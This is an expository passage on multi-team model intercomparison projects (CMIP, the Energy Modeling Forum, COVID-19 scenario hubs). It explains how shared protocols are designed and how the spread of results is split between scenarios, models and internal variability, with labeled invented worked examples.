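# Multi-team model intercomparison projects as a check on individual modelers

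## What a model intercomparison is and what it can check

In a model intercomparison, several teams run their own models on the same scenarios and report the same outputs. The teams work independently but follow one written protocol, which sets the scenarios, the fixed inputs and the quantities to report. Because they share these, there are fewer possible causes when two results differ. Macroeconomists and energy analysts have used the method since the 1970s, and climate scientists since the 1990s. Epidemiologists adopted it on a large scale during the COVID-19 pandemic.

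### The trouble with one model

A team that builds a model decides nearly everything about it, including the equations, the parameter values or the data used to estimate them, and when to stop working on it. The team looks for a mistake when a result is strange, but is less likely to recheck a result close to what everyone expected.

Modeling teams often use a Monte Carlo run to show how sure they are of a result. The team gives each uncertain parameter a range, draws values at random from those ranges, runs the model thousands of times and reports the spread of results. The model can be written as $y = f(x, \theta)$, where $x$ is the outside conditions, $\theta$ the parameters, $f$ the equations and $y$ the result. The Monte Carlo run varies $\theta$ over a distribution the team chose, but it doesn't change $f$. The spread therefore covers only the uncertainty the team thought to include,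 and leaves out any error caused by a mechanism missing from the equations.

An invented epidemic starts at 1,000 hospital admissions a week. Team A assumes exponential growth and runs its model with rates from 10% to 20% a week, because it is unsure of the true rate. After twelve weeks, its model gives between 3,100 and 8,900 admissions a week. Team B starts from the same growth rates but assumes that people see fewer friends as the wards fill, so growth slows and admissions level off at 3,000 a week (a logistic curve). Its range after twelve weeks is roughly 1,800 to 2,450. Both teams analyzed their uncertainty honestly, but their ranges don't overlap, and neither team could have found this out from its own runs.

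Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, checked projections from a project that collected several teams' results during the pandemic. A 95% interval should contain the observed figure 95% of the time, but for weekly cases, the median model's intervals contained it only about 40% of the time. The test used only weeks in which the assumed conditions were still close to events, so wrong assumptions about vaccination or new variants are unlikely to be the main explanation. The 40% figure doesn't show how much of the shortfall came from wrong equations and how much from parameter ranges that were too narrow.

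Modelers call these two sources parametric and structural uncertainty. Parametric uncertainty is about the parameter values within one model structure, such as whether admissions grow by 10% or 20% a week. Structural uncertainty is about which equations and mechanisms are right, such as whether people change their behavior as the wards fill. Fromm and Klein (1976), in *The NBER/NSF Model Comparison Seminar*, already listed uncertain coefficients and misspecified equations as separate sources of error in models of the US economy, alongside random disturbances and wrong input values.

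An intercomparison examines model structure by holding $x$ fixed and letting each team $i$ supply its own $f_i$ and $\theta_i$. Because the people change along with the equations, some of the differences between the results $y_i$ come from the teams' habits and mistakes rather than from rival theories of how an epidemic or an economy works.

### Scenarios, projections and ensembles

A scenario is a stated set of assumptions about outside conditions, with no probability attached. *Projected resurgence of COVID-19 in the United States in July—December 2021* describes an exercise with nine teams and four scenarios, in which national vaccination levelled off at 70% of the population in some scenarios and at 80% in others. A projection is the result a model gives if a scenario holds, such as weekly hospitalizations over six months if vaccination stops at 70%. A forecast is a claim about what will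 happen. To make one, a team would also have had to judge where vaccination would stop and what else might change by January. Howerton and colleagues acknowledge that the two are not always clearly separate in practice, but people who read a projection as a forecast will blame the model if the projected future doesn't happen, even though its builders never claimed to expect it.

Some scenarios are deliberately unrealistic. The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), which compares models of the whole physical climate, had its early participants raise atmospheric carbon dioxide in their models by 1% a year. According to the project history in PCMDI's *CMIP*, the resulting push on the climate grew nearly twice as fast as the actual human push in recent decades. The unrealistic rate was useful because every model responded clearly to it, and researchers could then try to explain why the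 responses differed.

An ensemble is either the set of results from several models or the single distribution made by combining them. The nine teams' projections for the 70% scenario are an ensemble in the first sense. Tebaldi and Knutti, in *The use of the multi-model ensemble in probabilistic climate projections*, call a set like this an "ensemble of opportunity" because it consists of whichever models were submitted. The nine teams had answered an open call, and nobody had picked them to cover the plausible ways of modeling the Delta variant, so there is no reason to treat their projections as a random sample.

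### How it differs from reviews, surveys, audits and validation

A literature review collects existing results. The studies have different start years, baselines and definitions of cost, so a reviewer can see that the answers differ but often can't find out why. Meta-analysis relates the published results statistically to features of the models. Huntington (2021), in *Model Evaluation for Policy Insights*, finds meta-analysis useful when the analyst knows beforehand which factors matter and every model can report the required data. It is harder when the models come from different disciplines and have very different formulations, as they often do.

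A survey of forecasters collects judgments, which may be based on one model, several models, or a hunch. The organizer can ask conditional questions, such as "What if vaccination stops at 70%?", but has no equations to inspect when two respondents disagree and can't rerun an answer with one mechanism switched off.

An auditor checks whether one model's program does what its builders intended, and can find errors such as a misplaced sign or a wrong unit. A model can pass an audit and still rest on bad equations, because the auditor takes the theory as given.

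People most often confuse model comparison, which sets models against each other, with validation, which tests a model against observations. In backcasting, a common form of validation, a team gives the model the actual outside conditions of a past period and checks whether it reproduces what happened. The macroeconomists of the 1970s did both validation and comparison in one exercise. They measured each model's errors against the recorded economy, and separately compared the models' responses to a change in government spending. Fromm and Klein saw that the comparison was needed because a model's error statistics are a poor guide to how it responds when policy changes.

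Even the error statistics need care, because a good fit to the past is weak validation if the builders used the same data to set the model's parameters. Over the period used to fit the equations, the models tracked output well enough that policymakers would have had little to worry about. Outside that period, errors were two or three times as large. The two economists warned that they had few periods outside the sample, but the pattern held for every model they could test this way.

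Validating scenario projections is even harder, because most scenarios describe futures that don't happen. Howerton and colleagues found that only 31% of "scenario-weeks" (one scenario in one week) were close enough to actual events to be useful for testing the models. A scenario in which carbon dioxide rises at exactly 1% a year has no observed outcome. Researchers can learn a good deal by comparing models on such a scenario, but they can't find out whether any of the models is right.

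### Where the method came from

In the early 1970s the National Bureau of Economic Research, with support from the National Science Foundation, brought the builders of the leading US macroeconomic models together in a seminar. Fromm and Klein reported results for eleven models, comparing how well they reproduced the economy of the 1960s and the effects they gave for spending, taxes and money. The builders ran this early comparison themselves because they thought outsiders had too often mishandled the models, and they relied on group discipline and a few outside scholars to keep it objective. They were also its main users, since they wanted to learn how to improve their equations. They did not look for a best model and did not think the results supported one, because each model did better on some variables and worse on others.

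Stanford University's Energy Modeling Forum, founded in 1976, brought model users into the comparisons. *Modeling for insights, not numbers* (Huntington, Weyant and Sweeney, 1982) explains the Forum as a remedy for large computer models producing so much numerical detail that it limited their influence on decisions. The Forum compares energy models on one topic at a time, and government agencies and companies use the results. By its own account, a working group has 50 to 100 members, half of them model builders and half model users. The first study, dated 1977 in the Forum's *EMF Publications*, examined how changes in the energy sector affect the rest of the economy, rather than forecasting energy consumption.

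CMIP, which compares how climate models respond to the same inputs, followed in 1995 under the World Climate Research Programme. Its first users were climate scientists, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, now draws on it heavily. *The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project* (Touzé‐Peiffer, Barberousse and Le Treut, 2020) describes the sixth phase as a basis of the panel's Sixth Assessment Report. The project has grown from 18 models in its first two phases to more than 50 modeling centers in the sixth, according to the World Climate Research Programme's *CMIP Overview*.

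In epidemiology, the forerunner was FluSight, an influenza forecasting challenge that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) launched in 2013. Two larger projects followed during the COVID-19 pandemic. Both were hubs, central data portals to which teams submit results in a common format. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, launched in April 2020, compared and combined forecasts one to four weeks ahead. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, launched in December 2020, did the same for projections months ahead, which is closer to what climate scientists mean by a model intercomparison. Health officials used its projections for national vaccine recommendations and to plan for later surges. In *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse*, Kerr, Borchering and colleagues (2025) count nearly two dozen hubs that run on one shared set of software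 tools, with the CDC and its European counterpart among the agencies that host or use them.

### What a comparison can show

A comparison might turn up an outlier or an error, the source of a disagreement, or the range of defensible answers.

Outliers are the easiest problem for a model intercomparison to find, and a team working alone can't find them. Reading the documentation won't reveal them either because, as Huntington points out, models with similar structures can respond quite differently to the same carbon tax. Users need to know whether a model's response is far from the others'. A comparison can also show that a model is not an outlier. Huntington describes US government economists who learned from a comparison that their model's cost of cutting emissions was close to the average of ten models, so it wasn't an unusually low estimate that favored the policy. Comparisons also reveal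 plain mistakes. Energy Modeling Forum's *About EMF Working Groups* describes a meeting at which the group decides whether the first runs are "plausible, consistent and complete" before it specifies the next ones.

But an outlier isn't necessarily wrong. In the macroeconomic seminar, the outlier was the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis model, which was based on monetarist theory, with the money supply as the main driver of the economy. Extra government spending had a much weaker lasting effect in this model than in the others. The comparison exposed that difference, but evidence from outside the exercise was needed to determine whether the St. Louis model or the others described the economy correctly.

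Tracing a disagreement to its source takes more work. One of the causes that Fromm and Klein identified was the treatment of trade. Some of their models took imports and exports as given, while others let them depend on incomes and prices. When the government spends more, incomes rise and people buy more foreign goods, so part of the stimulus goes abroad. A model with fixed trade leaves this out and will normally show a larger effect on output. Once somebody notices this, two teams with different results can argue about imports, for which there are data, instead of the total effect. Intercomparisons don't always get that far. PCMDI remarks that CMIP's investigators try to discover why models differ, "or (more typically)" just look for features on which the models agree or share a problem.

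Most readers look to an intercomparison for its range of answers, but I would put the least weight on a literal reading of that range. Before CMIP, climate models gave about 1.5 to 4.5°C of warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide, largely because they made different assumptions about clouds. A planner can learn more from that range than from any single model, because it shows that competent groups can defend both 2°C and 4°C. But it doesn't give the probability that the true value lies inside it. An ensemble of opportunity, made up of whatever models are available, may lack whole families of plausible models and may include poor ones that widen the range for no good reason.

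### Why agreement is not proof

The models in the macroeconomic seminar largely agreed. In most of the quarterly models, each extra dollar of government spending had raised nominal output by around two dollars after a year. The St. Louis model was the exception, and it was also the only one that didn't follow the Keynesian framework the others shared, in which spending depends on income and income on spending. The agreement among the other models is decent evidence of what that framework implies, but much weaker evidence that the framework is right, because the teams had all adopted it before they ran anything.

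The same problem exists in fields with far better physics, such as climate modeling. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) states that the errors of different models partly cancel to the extent that they are independent, so the ensemble average should be more accurate than the individual models. But it adds that the models also share systematic errors. If every team leaves out the same feedback, or takes the same mistaken cost figure from the same source, adding another model does not correct the error, and the narrow spread makes the results look more certain than they are. Energy models, for example, repeatedly projected too little solar power as a group. The IPCC also warned that the available models may share fundamental inadequacies whose effects nobody can quantify. A comparison cannot detect an error that all of its models make, because it works by looking for differences between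 them.

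## How a shared protocol is written and run

Protocol organizers decide which questions to answer, which scenarios the teams will run, which inputs everyone must share, which runs are compulsory, and how teams submit and check results. CMIP, the Energy Modeling Forum and the COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub all follow this process, but at very different speeds. The hub finished some rounds within weeks, while climate modelers run a new set of CMIP scenarios every six or seven years.

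### Choosing the question and writing the scenarios

The Forum's working groups of modelers and users usually start from a policy problem. *Key findings from the core North American scenarios* (Huntington, Bhargava and colleagues, 2020) reports on a study that began because agencies in Canada, Mexico and the United States often analyzed their own energy markets without considering the neighboring ones. About 50 people from universities, companies and government joined the group, and 17 teams ran models. The group wrote 13 core scenarios, including cheaper oil, cheaper gas, faster economic growth and a carbon tax.

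A scenario can copy a policy that a government is considering, but the policy may change before the teams finish. When the Obama administration proposed its Clean Power Plan for power stations, the Forum had the teams model a generic performance standard for the whole sector rather than guess the final rules. A later study used a simple cap on emissions with tradable permits. Huntington concedes that neither matched the eventual policy exactly, but thinks both were useful to policymakers. He adds that a scenario tied to one proposal can make it look like a winner or a loser, and people on the losing side may then distrust the models.

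The hub had much less time. Its emergency round on the Omicron variant included scenarios in which the variant caused severe disease, but by its release on January 4, 2022, the organizers no longer considered those scenarios plausible. They wrote new ones and published another round three weeks later.

A typical hub round combines two settings of each of two uncertain factors to make four scenarios. The COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub's *A Note on Scenario Modeling Hub Round 14* (2022) describes a round that combined a restricted or extended fall booster campaign with the presence or absence of a hypothetical new variant that fall. Comparing projected hospitalizations under the two campaigns gives the effect of extending the campaign, once with the variant and once without it. If the two effects differ, the value of extending the campaign depends on the variant, and officials have to consider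 both factors together. The hub projected that the extended campaign would reduce hospitalizations by more than 15% over fifty weeks in either case, so the argument for it didn't depend on predicting the variant.

Crossing factors can also show that one of them hardly matters. Round 12 crossed Omicron's severity with its ability to escape immunity, and the assumption about immune escape had little effect on any projection. But each additional factor with two options doubles the number of scenarios, so the organizers have to leave out most uncertainties.

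CMIP7, the current phase of CMIP, has seven emissions scenarios. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren et al., 2026) describes several rounds of consultation with researchers and users over their design. The medium scenario follows current policy, and in the high scenario governments roll policies back. The seven lead to between 1.6 and 3.3°C of warming by 2100, compared with 1.5 to 4.7°C for the previous set (Hausfather, 2026, *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*). The range is narrower because the scenario designers no longer consider a century dominated by coal plausible and no longer think the world can avoid overshooting 1.5°C. It is not a sign of growing agreement among climate models.

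### Which inputs to fix

CMIP supplies data files on greenhouse gases, land use, volcanic eruptions, the sun's output and other inputs for the whole period since 1850, so that differences in inputs don't cause models to disagree. But *An evolving Coupled Model Intercomparison Project phase 7 (CMIP7) and Fast Track* (Dunne, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) sets no specific requirements for how a center brings its model to a steady state before the experiments begin.

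Energy modelers argue most about the baseline, the future without the policy under study. The organizers can impose one baseline on every model or let each team use its own. Huntington compares standardizing the baseline to running a laboratory experiment at controlled temperature and pressure. The experiment isolates one relationship, but it doesn't show how uncertain the outcome is when temperature and pressure vary.

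An invented example shows how much this can matter. Two teams estimate the cost of cutting a country's emissions to 80 units. Cutting $q$ units costs $2q^2$ in Team A's model and $q^2$ in Team B's, so any given cut costs twice as much in Team A's model. But Team A expects emissions of 120 units without the policy, and Team B expects 150.

| Baseline | Cost in A's model | Cost in B's model |
|---|---|---|
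| Each team's own | 3,200 | 4,900 |
| 120 for both | 3,200 | 1,600 |
| 150 for both | 9,800 | 4,900 |

When each team uses its own baseline, B's model gives a higher cost, and a reader would draw the wrong conclusion about its cost equation. A common baseline corrects that. But if the organizers publish only the runs with a baseline of 120, the government sees costs from 1,600 to 3,200 and doesn't learn that one team expected a much harder task. The full range, from 1,600 to 9,800, appears only if both teams run both baselines, which doubles the work.

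The North American study compromised by letting each team keep its own reference case and specifying common changes to it, such as an oil price that falls gradually to 50% below the team's reference level by 2050. Teams that were unsure of their assumptions could borrow growth rates and oil prices from a US government outlook. This approach keeps the teams' disagreement about the future visible. But a 50% cut from a high oil price is a bigger change in dollars than the same cut from a low one, so some differences in response still come from the baselines.

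Climate modelers can likewise prescribe the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air, so that every model has the same amount, or prescribe emissions and let each model work out how much the oceans and plants absorb. Dunne and colleagues report that when CMIP6 models ran from historical emissions, their carbon dioxide levels in 2014 ranged from 15 parts per million too low to 20 too high. This disagreement is substantial compared with the actual rise since 1850, a little over 110 parts per million, and it does not appear in runs with prescribed concentrations. The CMIP7 scenario designers want most scenarios run from emissions where a model can do it, because this represents the uncertainty better. The protocol keeps prescribed concentrations for its idealized experiments, which are meant to isolate the climate's response.

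Another drawback of sharing inputs is that a mistake in a shared file affects every model that uses it, so comparing those models is a poor way to find the mistake. In February 2026, CMIP (2026) told modeling centers that the ozone data for the historical period was not continuous with the data for the pre-industrial control run. The corrected version contained about 10% more ozone, and the project's leaders recommended that centers using the old file rerun their historical simulations if they could. In April, CMIP replaced the emissions files for two scenarios because a faulty version had set emissions from burning vegetation to zero.

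The right amount of harmonization depends on the question. A team that wants to know why two models respond differently to a carbon tax should give both the same baseline, but a government that wants to know how much a target might cost should let the baselines differ unless it is confident about the baseline itself. If there is enough money and computer time, it is better to include both sets of runs. Some comparisons of electricity models have harmonized nearly everything to see how much the results depend on the teams themselves.

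### Required runs and diagnostic shocks

CMIP requires every participating model to complete a small set of experiments called the DECK (Diagnosis, Evaluation and Characterization of Klima, the German word for climate). In CMIP7 these include a control run with pre-industrial conditions, a simulation of 1850 to 2021, and an atmosphere-only run with observed sea temperatures. At the recommended lengths, a center has to simulate roughly a thousand years with its full model before it runs any optional experiments.

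Several of the required runs are diagnostic, meaning that every model receives the same simple shock. In one, carbon dioxide rises by 1% a year, as in the early phases of CMIP. In another, it jumps to four times the pre-industrial level on the first day and stays there. Climate scientists interpret the response to this jump with a simple energy balance,

$$N = F - \lambda T,$$

where $N$ is the net energy flowing into the planet, $F$ the initial push from the extra carbon dioxide, $T$ the warming so far, and $\lambda$ the additional energy the planet loses to space for each degree of warming. Warming stops when $N$ reaches zero, at $T = F/\lambda$. Four times the carbon dioxide is two doublings, so half of this warming is an estimate of the warming from one.

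Two models can reach the same answer for different reasons. Suppose one has $F = 7.2$ watts per square meter and $\lambda = 1.2$, and another has $F = 9$ and $\lambda = 1.5$. Both warm by 6°C, so comparing temperatures alone would show no difference. CMIP7 therefore also requires runs in which the sea surface stays at its pre-industrial temperature while carbon dioxide quadruples. Since the oceans can't warm, $N$ stays close to $F$, and researchers can measure the push directly. Giving every model the same gas concentrations doesn't fully harmonize the push, because models differ in how strongly the gas acts on the energy balance.

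A diagnostic shock is informative about the real problem only if the model responds similarly to both. Dunne and colleagues note that the response to a doubling of CO2 is sometimes very different from a scaled-down response to a quadrupling. CMIP7 therefore offers a separate, optional doubling experiment.

Energy modelers use diagnostic runs to measure elasticities, the percentage changes in quantities when a price changes by 1%. In a 2013 gas study, the Forum compared a reference case with a case in which gas was harder to extract. Demand conditions were the same in both, so the higher price moved each model along its own demand curve. If the price is 20% higher and gas use is 6% lower, the elasticity is $\ln 0.94/\ln 1.20$, or about −0.3. Teams can compare that number with historical data, which they can't do with a projection for 2050.

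Beyond the DECK, participation in CMIP is voluntary. Separate groups of researchers run their own intercomparison projects on topics such as aerosols, the carbon cycle or past climates, using CMIP's data standards. CMIP6 endorsed 22 of these projects and combined their requests on one timetable, and modeling centers came under heavy pressure to finish everything in time for the IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report. CMIP7 lets the projects set their own timetables. After two rounds of consultation with centers and the wider community, CMIP selected a smaller group of the projects' experiments, called the Assessment Fast Track. It recommended that centers run these first for the next IPCC report, but centers can decline any of them. The Fast Track includes most of the future scenarios, as well as historical runs in which only greenhouse gases, only aerosols or only natural causes change.

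The Forum can't require as much, because its models cover different things. In the North American study, the reference case and four others had results from ten or more models, and each of the remaining cases had results from six or fewer. So few models could properly represent new pipelines and power lines that the overview left those cases out. Because of these gaps, the averages for two scenarios may come from different sets of models, so it is safer to compare two runs of the same model.

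### Submission, checking and release

Teams also need a common format for their results. CMIP publishes a list of requested variables and sets standards for names, units and grids. *CMIP7 data request* (Ruane, 2025) describes an extensive consultation, for impacts and adaptation alone, to settle what users needed. The Forum's teams report only the variables their models cover, mostly production, consumption, trade and prices.

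The hub needs entire probability distributions. For each scenario, place, week and outcome, a team submits quantiles, the values its model expects the outcome to stay below with a given probability, such as 2.5%, 50% or 97.5%. Every team uses the same list of probabilities, so the organizers can combine the distributions without running any of the models. But weekly quantiles don't record which values belong to the same simulated epidemic. If half of a team's simulations peak in January and half in March, each week's quantiles reflect the peaks of at most half the simulations, and the epidemic can look milder than it is in any of them. Teams can avoid this by submitting samples, which are complete simulated epidemics, and the hubs' shared software accepts both formats. Combining different teams' results can flatten peaks in a similar way, and the Round 14 note included a warning about this.

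The hub's organizers and teams compare and review the projections before release. CMIP, which has far more data, automates part of the checking. Each center must document its model, have the documentation reviewed, and run its files through software that checks them against the data standards, though a file can pass this test and still contain a bad simulation. The World Climate Research Programme (WCRP) has also launched a Rapid Evaluation Framework to assess the Fast Track results themselves.

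CMIP7 is running close to its deadline. Making the Fast Track optional reduced the demands on modeling centers but didn't give them more time. The new publication system was due to open on May 11, 2026, but wasn't ready until early June. In April, researchers who model the impacts of climate change had already asked centers for unpublished historical runs, because they feared missing the next IPCC report. Hausfather wrote in early September that modeling groups were just getting started on the full simulations of the new scenarios. By November 16, some results were available. EERIE's *All things CMIP7* (2026) describes a seminar on data that centers had submitted or were about to submit. CLIVAR, a research program on climate variability, plans a three-day workshop in January 2027 to analyze the simulations available by then, ahead of an IPCC deadline on March 15.

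### Explaining the differences with a simple model

Once the results are in, someone has to work out why they differ. In the Forum's first study, in 1977, the group did this by placing the results of much larger models on a simple benchmark curve. The group wanted to know how much long-run economic output would fall if energy became scarce. The main factor was how easily firms could replace energy with labor and capital.

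A textbook production function, used here only as an illustration, shows why that factor matters so much. Let

$$Y = \left[0.05\,E^{\rho} + 0.95\,K^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma},$$

where $Y$ is output, $E$ energy, $K$ all other inputs, and $\sigma$ the elasticity of substitution between them. All quantities start at 1, and energy accounts for 5% of costs. If energy use halves and $K$ doesn't change, output falls by about 5% when $\sigma$ is 0.5, by 13% when it is 0.2 and by 30% when it is 0.1. A disagreement between 5% and 30% might therefore come down to one parameter. If a model lies well away from the curve, some other mechanism must be at work. In the 1977 study, investment was one: scarcer energy also reduced the formation of new capital, which lowered output further.

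EMF 24, a later study of US climate policy, used a cost curve in a similar way. The group plotted the total cost of a policy against the total emissions it avoided, using runs with tradable permits. Because permits let firms cut emissions wherever it is cheapest, these runs trace the lowest cost of each reduction. The group then added runs in which only one of the many options was flexible, and used their distance from the curve to measure how inefficient each restriction was.

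Huntington considers benchmarks very effective and regrets that few studies use them. A simple benchmark model may leave out something a participant considers essential. To put numbers on the benchmark, the organizers also need to understand all the models in depth before they write the scenarios, but gaining that understanding is often the reason for holding the comparison.

### Insights or numbers

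The 1982 paper on the Forum was titled "Modeling for insights, not numbers", and Huntington still defended that view in 2021. His main reason is that energy market projections depend on assumptions about growth, oil prices and policy that nobody can make reliably. Looking back, he found that early studies that gave a believable account of how a market works did better than those that tried to anticipate its future. Some government participants changed the price elasticity of energy demand in their own models after discussing it with other analysts. They could use what they learned in later decisions, whereas a projected oil price would soon have been out of date.

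But users often need a number. A US government working group ran three integrated assessment models on standardized scenarios to estimate the social cost of carbon, the damage in dollars from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. Agencies need such a figure to weigh a regulation's climate benefits against its costs. The economist Robert Pindyck objected that the estimates depended heavily on the discount rate and on poorly known damages, and left out unlikely catastrophes. Gilbert Metcalf and James Stock replied that the estimates were a useful first step despite these limits. Huntington is more optimistic about using the models to learn how the system works than about using them to put a value on something so uncertain.

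The contrast between insights and numbers is too sharp, though. The North American study's conclusion that oil and gas production responds only modestly to prices, with elasticities below one, is an insight, but it is also a numerical claim that could be wrong. Huntington accepts that a poor baseline forecast can seriously bias the estimated cost of an emissions target, so even someone who only wants to understand a policy's effects can't ignore the forecast.

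His view is more convincing as advice about which numbers to trust. If an error affects two scenarios equally, it cancels when a team subtracts one from the other, so the estimated effect of a policy may be more reliable than the projected level. But the hub's results show that the effect can also be very uncertain. Assuming no new variant, Round 14 projected 1.7 million hospitalizations over fifty weeks, with a 95% interval from 503,000 to 4.5 million. It projected that the extended booster campaign would prevent 348,000 of them, but the 95% interval ran from 759,000 fewer hospitalizations to 64,000 more, so even the direction of the effect was uncertain. A hospital planning its beds would still have needed the projected total as well.

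## Splitting the spread between scenarios and models

A planner who sees warming estimates for 2100 running from 1°C to nearly 5°C will want to know whether the scenarios or the models account for most of that range. Research might narrow the range if most of it comes from the models, but better models won't help much if most of it comes from the scenarios. When every model has run every scenario, climate scientists approach the question by splitting the variance of the results, which is their average squared distance from the mean, into a part due to scenarios and a part due to models. They use the variance because the contributions of unrelated causes add up to the total, which isn't true of ranges or standard deviations.

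### A split by hand

In this invented grid, three models give the warming in 2100, in °C, under low and high emissions.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Scenario mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low emissions | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| High emissions | 3.0 | 3.8 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Model mean | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.2 | 2.6 |

Both scenario means are 1.2 away from the overall mean of 2.6, so the scenario variance is $1.2^2 = 1.44$. The three model means are 0.6 below, equal to, and 0.6 above the overall mean, so the model variance is $(0.36 + 0 + 0.36)/3 = 0.24$.

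Adding these two effects doesn't quite reproduce the grid. Model A is 0.6 cooler than average, so the sums are 0.8 under low emissions and 3.2 under high emissions, but the model gives 1.0 and 3.0. The sums for Model C are off by the same amounts in the opposite direction, and those for Model B are exact. The average squared error is $4 \times 0.04/6 = 0.027$. Statisticians call this the interaction, and it arises here because the models' results differ more under high emissions than under low. The total variance is 1.707, of which the scenarios contribute 84%, the models 14% and the interaction 2%.

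Removing part of the variance reduces the standard deviation by a smaller percentage. If the three models came to agree completely, the variance would fall by 16%, but the standard deviation would fall by only 8%, from 1.31 to 1.20°C. Blanusa, López-Zurita and Rasp (2022), in *The role of internal variability in global climate projections of extreme events*, report standard deviations alongside the shares of variance because decision-makers think in real units.

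The shares also depend on which scenarios the organizers chose. Suppose they add an extreme scenario in which the models give 5.2, 6.0 and 6.8°C.

| Source | Two scenarios | Three scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | 1.44 (84%) | 3.53 (92%) |
| Model | 0.24 (14%) | 0.30 (8%) |
| Interaction | 0.027 (2%) | 0.024 (under 1%) |

The models' share has nearly halved, although nobody changed a model and the model variance rose. A reader who saw only the percentages might think the modelers had made progress. CMIP7 could give the opposite false impression, because its narrower range of scenarios will tend to raise the models' share even if the models disagree as much as before.

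### Internal variability

Real climate models add a third source of variance. If a center runs one model twice on the same scenario, with slightly different starting conditions, the warm and cool years come in a different order, and whole decades can differ. Climate scientists call this internal variability. Hawkins and Sutton (2009), in *The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions*, included it in a split that later climate studies have widely adopted:

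$$T = M + I + S,$$

where $T$ is the total variance at a given time and place, $M$ the model uncertainty, $I$ the internal variability and $S$ the scenario uncertainty. If $x_{m,s}$ is the response of model $m$ to scenario $s$, and $\varepsilon_{m,s,t}$ its fluctuation around that response in year $t$, the three terms are

$$M = \operatorname{mean}_s\big[\operatorname{var}_m(x_{m,s})\big], \quad I = \operatorname{mean}_m\big[\operatorname{var}_{s,t}(\varepsilon_{m,s,t})\big], \quad S = \operatorname{var}_s\big[\operatorname{mean}_m(x_{m,s})\big].$$

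So $M$ is the variance across models within one scenario, averaged over the scenarios. $I$ is the variance of a model's fluctuations, averaged over the models, and $S$ is the variance of the scenario means. (Hawkins and Sutton also gave more weight to models that matched recent warming, but this made little difference.)

They used one run for each combination of 15 models and three scenarios from the third phase of CMIP. A single run doesn't show how much of a warm decade is a response to emissions and how much is chance, so they fitted a smooth curve, a fourth-order polynomial, to each temperature series from 1950 to 2099. They treated the curve as the model's response and the departures from it as internal variability.

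For temperature averaged over the coming decade, internal variability accounted for 40 to 60% of the variance in most regions. By the fourth decade, model uncertainty was the largest part almost everywhere, and near the poles it exceeded 70%. By the ninth decade, scenario uncertainty was the largest part over much of the globe, but model uncertainty was still larger at high latitudes, where models differ in how they represent feedbacks from melting ice and other processes.

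Hawkins and Sutton concluded from this that spending on better climate predictions could pay for itself. Over the next few decades, which matter most for sea walls and similar projects, the uncertainty comes mainly from sources that climate science might reduce, and adaptation costs more when planners have to allow for a wider range. But a large $M$ shows only that the models disagree, and research won't necessarily make them agree. Hawkins and Sutton acknowledged that the uncertainty about the long-run warming from doubled carbon dioxide had shrunk little since 1990.

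### Replacing the fitted curve

The fitted curve is the weak point of this method. The climate has natural swings that last for decades, and a flexible curve will follow such a swing as if it were a response to emissions. Two models that respond identically to emissions but are in different phases of a swing will then appear to respond differently, and some internal variability will be counted in $M$.

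*Partitioning climate projection uncertainty with multiple large ensembles and CMIP5/6* (Lehner, Deser and colleagues, 2020) avoids the curve by using large ensembles from seven models. For each ensemble, a modeling center ran one model 16 to 100 times on the same high-emissions scenario, changing only the starting conditions. The average of these runs is a good estimate of the model's response because the chance fluctuations largely cancel. The variance between the runs measures internal variability directly, and $M$ is the variance across the seven averages. Few of the centers had made such ensembles for more than one scenario, so $S$ comes from 28 models in CMIP5, the project's fifth phase.

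They also used the ensembles to test the old method. They took the runs of a single model, treated each as if it came from a different model, and fitted the polynomial to it. The correct value of $M$ was zero, so any positive value was an error of the method. For global temperature, this error peaked at about 10% of the total variance around 2020, or between 8 and 20% depending on the model, and fell below 5% by 2040. For the British Isles, the peak ranged from 10 to 50%. The old method is therefore adequate for the globe but can be badly wrong for a region. Using many models reduces the error, because the errors in their fitted curves partly average out. Globally, the old method applied to the 28 CMIP5 models gave nearly the same shares as the seven ensembles.

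The better method gave the same broad pattern for global temperature. Internal variability matters most at first, then model uncertainty for much of the first half of the century, and scenario uncertainty from about mid-century. But model uncertainty still makes up about 45% of the variance in global rain and snowfall in the last decade of the century, and for winter precipitation near Seattle, internal variability accounts for more than 70% even then. Somebody planning drainage in Seattle would therefore gain little from models agreeing on the average response.

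Model uncertainty was larger in CMIP6 than in CMIP5, both in degrees and as a share of the total. Averaged over a map of temperature changes for 2045 to 2054, models accounted for 65% of the uncertainty in CMIP6 and 26% in CMIP5. Some of that gap arises because the scenarios separate after 2005 in CMIP5 but only after 2014 in CMIP6, so the CMIP6 scenarios had less time to diverge by mid-century. Much of the rest comes from a group of CMIP6 models that warm strongly. When Lehner and colleagues compared global precipitation at the same levels of warming instead of in the same years, the two generations showed almost the same uncertainty. Giving less weight to models that had missed the recent warming trend also brought the two generations' temperature projections closer together. Still, the newer models disagreed more about temperature, which suggests that research does not steadily reduce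 $M$.

Published shares are also hard to compare because the formulas differ. In the invented grid, the variance across models is 0.107 under low emissions and 0.427 under high. Hawkins and Sutton's formula averages the two. The result, 0.267, is the model variance plus the interaction, and it raises the models' share to 16%. Lehner and colleagues calculated $M$ from the high scenario alone. With $M = 0.427$ and $S = 1.44$, the share is 23%. The models' share is therefore 14%, 16% or 23% for the same six numbers, depending on the definition.

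### Parameters or structure

Each climate model usually enters CMIP with one set of parameter values, so $M$ mixes structural and parametric uncertainty. In *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment of Climate Change*, Gillingham, Nordhaus and colleagues (2018) tried to separate the two for six integrated assessment models, which combine the economy, the energy system and the climate. They wanted to know whether disagreement between such models is a fair measure of total uncertainty, as readers of multi-model studies often assume.

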